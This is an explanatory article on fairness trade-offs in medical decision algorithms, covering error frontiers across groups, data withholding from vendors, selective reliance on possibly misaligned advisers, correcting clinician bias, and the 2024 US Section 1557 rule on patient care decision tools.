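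The shape of the frontier depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced or group-skewed. They are group-balanced if the algorithm that is best for each group gives that group a lower error than the other group. For example, suppose a blood test settles the question for 70% of men and 70% of women. The rest have a middling result, which means that treatment is needed for 80% of the men but only 20% of the women. An algorithm that doesn't know the patient's sex has to treat these men and women alike:

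| Rule for middling results | Error for men | Error for women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone | 6% | 24% |
| Treat half, chosen at random | 15% | 15% |
| Treat nobody | 24% | 6% |
| Treat men only | 6% | 6% |

Without information about sex, reducing one group's error means increasing the other's. Adding that information removes the conflict here, because each group can have the rule that suits it. Liang and colleagues prove that with group-balanced inputs, fairness can never justify a change that increases both groups' errors.

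Inputs are group-skewed if one group has the lower error even under the algorithm that is best for the other group. This can happen when hospitals record data more accurately for high-income patients than for low-income ones. In a numerical example from the paper, a score leads to the wrong decision for 25% of one group and 33% of the other, and the same rule is best for both. Call them high-income and low-income patients. The possible designs include:

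| Design | Error for high-income patients | Error for low-income patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the score for everyone | 25% | 33% |
| Ignore the score for everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Ignore the score for a third of high-income patients | 33% | 33% |

An algorithm without data on patients' incomes can close the gap only by ignoring the score, which makes decisions worse for everyone. With that data, it can close the gap by harming only high-income patients. Neither approach helps any low-income patient, so a hospital that wants to help them needs better data about them.

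Liang and colleagues include such designs on the frontier because some people prefer them, but take no position on whether that preference is right. They cite an experiment by Fisman and colleagues (2007) in which 31% of participants chose more equal payoffs even when this left everyone with less.

### Withholding an input when someone else builds the algorithm

A hospital often controls the data but not the algorithm. It might withhold or blur some patient data before passing the rest to a vendor that cares only about accuracy. Liang and colleagues report that administrators at the University of California, Berkeley did something similar in 1997, when they grouped applicants' admission test scores into intervals before passing them to the law school's admissions committee.

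Through this indirect control, the hospital can bring about any pair of errors that an algorithm with the original data could achieve, as long as the vendor does at least as well as it would with no data. The proof turns the data into recommendations, and the obedience constraint again sets the limit, this time applied to the vendor.

In the income example, an egalitarian hospital that can't use patients' incomes should withhold the score, because any information about the score would help the vendor more with high-income patients and widen the gap between the two groups. A utilitarian or Rawlsian hospital should share it, since both groups' errors fall. If an egalitarian hospital can use incomes, it has a better option than withholding the score. It can replace the score with a random one for a third of high-income patients and leave all other scores unchanged. The vendor will still find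 the scores worth using.

Liang and colleagues prove a general version of this. When group identity is available, withholding another input entirely is never the best choice if that input could change the right decision for some patients in the worse-off group. If both groups start with the same lowest possible error, the input must be able to change the right decision for some patients in each group.

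Excluding group identity makes every hospital worse off when the other inputs are group-balanced, as the blood test is, but some hospitals lose nothing by excluding it when those inputs are group-skewed. Knowing patients' incomes wouldn't help the utilitarian or the Rawlsian hospital, because the same rule is already best for both groups.

These results compare what a hospital could achieve by adjusting the data with and without group identity. They don't show that it should hand over group identity without adjusting the data. Suppose a vendor's algorithm has an error of 20% in both groups, and group identity would let the vendor reduce one group's error to 10%. Nobody would be worse off, but the errors would no longer be equal. An egalitarian hospital that could only share group identity or withhold it would therefore withhold it.

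If the vendor gives some weight to accuracy in both groups, sharing the full data can't raise either group's error, so in this model the only reason for a ban is the gap in error between the groups. A vendor that profits from mistakes in one group is more dangerous because it could use group identity to target that group. Even then, Liang and colleagues find that a hospital with group-balanced inputs does better if it can use group identity when adjusting the data, unless the vendor is too strongly opposed to that group's interests.

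### Who gains when a hospital relies on AI selectively

A hospital that fears misalignment also treats groups differently. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, it relies on the algorithm only in groups with base rates near the treatment threshold, and sets a treatment rate for each group. The model ranks designs by the hospital's payoff over all patients, so what follows about who gains and who loses is an inference from it. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the designs described earlier lead to these shares of wrong decisions:

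| Age group (base rate) | No algorithm | Aligned algorithm, best case | Misaligned algorithm, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 to 39 (4/9) | 44% | 28% | 50% |
| 40 to 75 (7/10) | 30% | 23% | 33% |
| Over 75 (1/10) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

By this measure, selective reliance looks fair if the algorithm is aligned. Without advice, a hospital makes the most mistakes in groups with base rates near the threshold, and those are the groups where it uses the algorithm. The gap between the youngest and oldest patients narrows from 34 to 18 percentage points. If the algorithm is misaligned, the gap widens to 40 points because the youngest patients bear most of the harm.

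The results change if the hospital looks only at patients who need treatment. With an aligned algorithm, 38% of those aged 18 to 39 get it, compared with all of those aged 40 to 75 and none of those over 75. One in ten patients over 75 needs treatment, but none of them can get it, however clear the evidence on their scans. Patients over 75 are no worse off than they would be without the algorithm, and they are safe from a misaligned one, but they miss out on a benefit that other patients receive.

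Dividing patients into smaller groups would reduce this problem. Suppose a fifth of patients over 75 have a symptom that raises their base rate to 40%, leaving 2.5% for the others. By the formula given earlier, the hospital should rely on the algorithm for patients with the symptom until the weight on the worst case reaches 0.83, compared with 0.56 if it treats all over-75s as one group. To divide patients this way, the hospital needs reliable past data on the symptom.

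Errors in past data can also harm a group twice. If doctors have missed half the cases in a group whose true base rate is 0.4, the recorded rate is 0.2. The hospital would then stop relying on the algorithm at a weight of 0.63 instead of 0.83. At a weight of 0.7, it would treat nobody in the group, whereas with correct records it would have used the algorithm to find some of the missed cases.

### Hiding group membership from someone who can see it

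One response to unfairness is to make recommendations that reveal nothing about a patient's group. This is equivalent to statistical parity, a fairness standard that requires each recommendation to be equally common in every group. In *Private Private Information*, He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2021) show how to make such recommendations as informative as possible when the adviser knows each person's true state.

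Applied to groups of equal size with base rates of 0.4 and 0.2, their method gives three recommendations. Per 100 patients in each group:

| Recommendation | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 20, all of whom need treatment | 20, all of whom need treatment |
| Middle | 20, all of whom need treatment | 20, none of whom needs it |
| Low | 60, none of whom needs it | 60, none of whom needs it |

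A clinician who doesn't know a patient's group can gain only from the "high" recommendations, since "middle" means the patient needs treatment with probability 1/2. The average payoff per patient is 0.2, compared with 0.3 if the clinician is told exactly which patients need treatment. But a clinician can usually see a patient's age or sex. If the groups differ in such a trait, the clinician can work out exactly who needs treatment and will treat 40% of Group A and 20% of Group B. The groups are then treated at different rates despite receiving equal recommendations, although in this case the difference is correct.

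Hiding group membership can do harm when the clinician has a false belief about the groups. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a person who overestimates the difference between two groups and updates their beliefs after seeing an algorithm's prediction. For example, a clinician might believe that the average severity of a disease is 60 for men and 40 for women when it is actually 52 and 48.

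| | Prediction that ignores sex | Predictions for each sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the algorithm predicts | 50 for everyone | 52 for men, 48 for women |
| Gap if the hospital applies the predictions directly | 0 | 4 |
| Gap in the clinician's estimates | 20 | 12 |

The prediction of 50 matches the average of the clinician's own beliefs, so it gives the clinician no reason to revise the gap they believe exists between men and women. Separate predictions for men and women would narrow that gap. If the clinician gives them the same weight as their own beliefs, the estimates become 56 and 44, a gap of 12, and the gap would approach the true value of 4 if the predictions were based on more data. Removing sex from the algorithm therefore makes automated decisions more equal but this clinician's decisions less equal.

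The result depends on whether the clinician overestimates or underestimates the difference between the groups. If they believed there was no difference, separate predictions would widen the gap in their estimates from 0 to 2, but make the estimates more accurate.

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea on 1,241 online participants, who guessed how well people had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw each person's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. Some saw averages that combined men and women, and others saw separate averages. Women had done better overall, but participants who saw combined averages rated men higher on average. Those who saw separate averages rated men and women about equally.

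The mistake in this preliminary result seems to have come from misunderstanding how education and age relate to men's and women's scores, rather than from prejudice against women. When the researchers compared men and women of the same age and education, participants given combined averages rated them about equally. Separate averages raised the ratings of women above those of men in this comparison, which made the guesses more accurate but less equal. Whether the gender information improved fairness depends on whether fairness means equal ratings or equally accurate ones.

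### Unequal reliance in clinical practice

Patients may also get different treatment because clinicians differ in how much they rely on AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's flags. If one group of patients tends to go to radiologists who reject many flags, that group will benefit less from equally accurate flags. The study compared radiologists, not groups of patients, so it shows only how such a difference could arise.

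Clinicians' uncertainty could have a similar effect. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment were most easily swayed, by both good and bad advice, when they were unsure of the diagnosis. If a disease looks different in a group that clinicians rarely see, they will more often be unsure about those patients. The algorithm's quality then matters most for that group, which may also have the least training data.

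Sagona and colleagues report that Black, Hispanic and Native American communities in the United States have lower baseline trust in the health system because of past injustices and continuing inequities. They warn that AI could deepen this distrust, and argue that trust affects whether people seek care at all. Their article reviews earlier research and has no new data on whether AI has had this effect. If AI did lead more patients in these communities to avoid care, an algorithm with equal error rates across groups would still help these communities less.

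### Should an algorithm correct a biased decision-maker?

An algorithm that can predict how a person's decisions differ between groups could adjust its recommendations to cancel out that person's bias. Xu and Dean give the example of a judge who decides whether to release defendants before trial and is more lenient towards women. Decisions are on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher numbers are more favourable to the defendant. Suppose a man and a woman should both get 0.4. If the algorithm recommended 0.4 for both, the woman would get a more favourable decision than the man. So it recommends 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man, and the judge decides on 0.4 for both.

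The argument for this is that the final decision is what affects people. A recommendation that treats groups equally leaves the judge's bias in place. The adjustment removes the effect of that bias without replacing the judge, and it needs only a record of past decisions.

One objection is that the judge's leniency may not be a bias. Xu and Dean acknowledge that the judge might be acting on knowledge of the two groups, and cite a 1990 study which found that women were more likely than men to appear in court if released. A clinician who treats men and women differently may likewise be responding to symptoms that the algorithm can't detect. In that case, an adjustment would cancel out the clinician's knowledge along with any prejudice.

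The adjustment also has to fit the clinician. Suppose a clinician halves the odds of heart disease for every woman, so that a woman with a true probability of 60% is judged to have a probability of 43% and goes untreated. An algorithm that doubles the odds for women would report 75%, and the clinician would arrive at the correct 60%. But an unbiased colleague would accept the inflated numbers. For a woman with a true probability of 40%, the algorithm would report 57%, and the colleague would treat her needlessly. A hospital would need a different adjustment for each clinician and would have to update it whenever that clinician's habits changed.

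Steering also stops working once the person discovers it, and this may harm some groups more than others. In Xu and Dean's model, the judge and the algorithm play a separate cheap-talk game for each group, so the advice would be least precise for the group towards which the judge is most biased. Trying to correct unequal leniency could therefore make accuracy differ between groups.

The strongest objection to altering the reported probabilities is that clinicians would be given false numbers. A clinician accountable for a decision can't defend it, or notice an error in it, if the reported probability isn't what the algorithm calculated. It is therefore better to start by giving clinicians true information about each group. In the model of Gillis and colleagues, this reduces an exaggerated belief without misleading clinicians who never held one. It won't help if a clinician knows the facts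 and still prefers one group, but a hospital can address that openly, for example by reviewing the clinician's decisions or requiring a second opinion.

Truthful information can also make selection fairer without any reference to groups. *Majorized Bayesian Persuasion and Fair Selection* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2024) studies a decision-maker who always chooses the candidate with the highest expected value. Suppose two patients need the same operating slot. One would certainly gain 5 from it, and the other is equally likely to gain 8 or nothing. Without more information, the first patient always gets the slot, because the second would gain only 4 on average. If a test reveals the second patient's true gain, each gets the slot half the time. The first patient's expected gain falls from 5 to 2.5, the second's rises from 0 to 4, and the total rises from 5 to 6.5. However, the researchers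 show that revealing everything can be far from fair when there are more than two possible levels of benefit, so what to reveal still requires careful design.

### The US rule on patient care decision tools

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this prohibition to tools that support decisions about patient care. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, the rule covers both software and non-automated tools such as triage flowcharts.

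Hospitals and other organisations covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools take protected traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. They had to comply by 1 May 2025. Shortly before that date, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that HHS's enforcement plans had become less clear, because the department had changed priorities, reorganised and taken down some of its online guidance.

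The rule on decision tools was still in force in June 2026. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* on 22 October 2025. The rest of the rule, including § 92.210 on decision tools, remains in force. An HHS press release (2026) also described the rule's core protections as still in effect.

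The duty to identify tools and reduce their risks implies that using a protected trait is not automatically discrimination, but it does require a hospital to examine several of the designs discussed here. Fudenberg and Liang's example divides patients by age, a protected trait, so a hospital that excluded everyone over 75 from an algorithm's benefits would need a good reason. Reporting a false probability for women to offset a clinician's bias would be harder to defend, since two patients with the same medical evidence would get different probabilities because of their sex.

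Liang and colleagues point out that an algorithm can be formally blind to group identity even if someone added noise to only one group's data before the vendor received it. Two people who differ only in their group could then get different decisions, and it is unclear whether the law should judge the algorithm alone or the whole procedure. Courts have already rejected some open uses of race. Banerjee and colleagues cite US Supreme Court decisions against racial quotas in 1978 and race-based affirmative action in 2023, but both concerned university admissions, so they don't settle what a hospital may do to make a medical algorithm useful to more of its patients.
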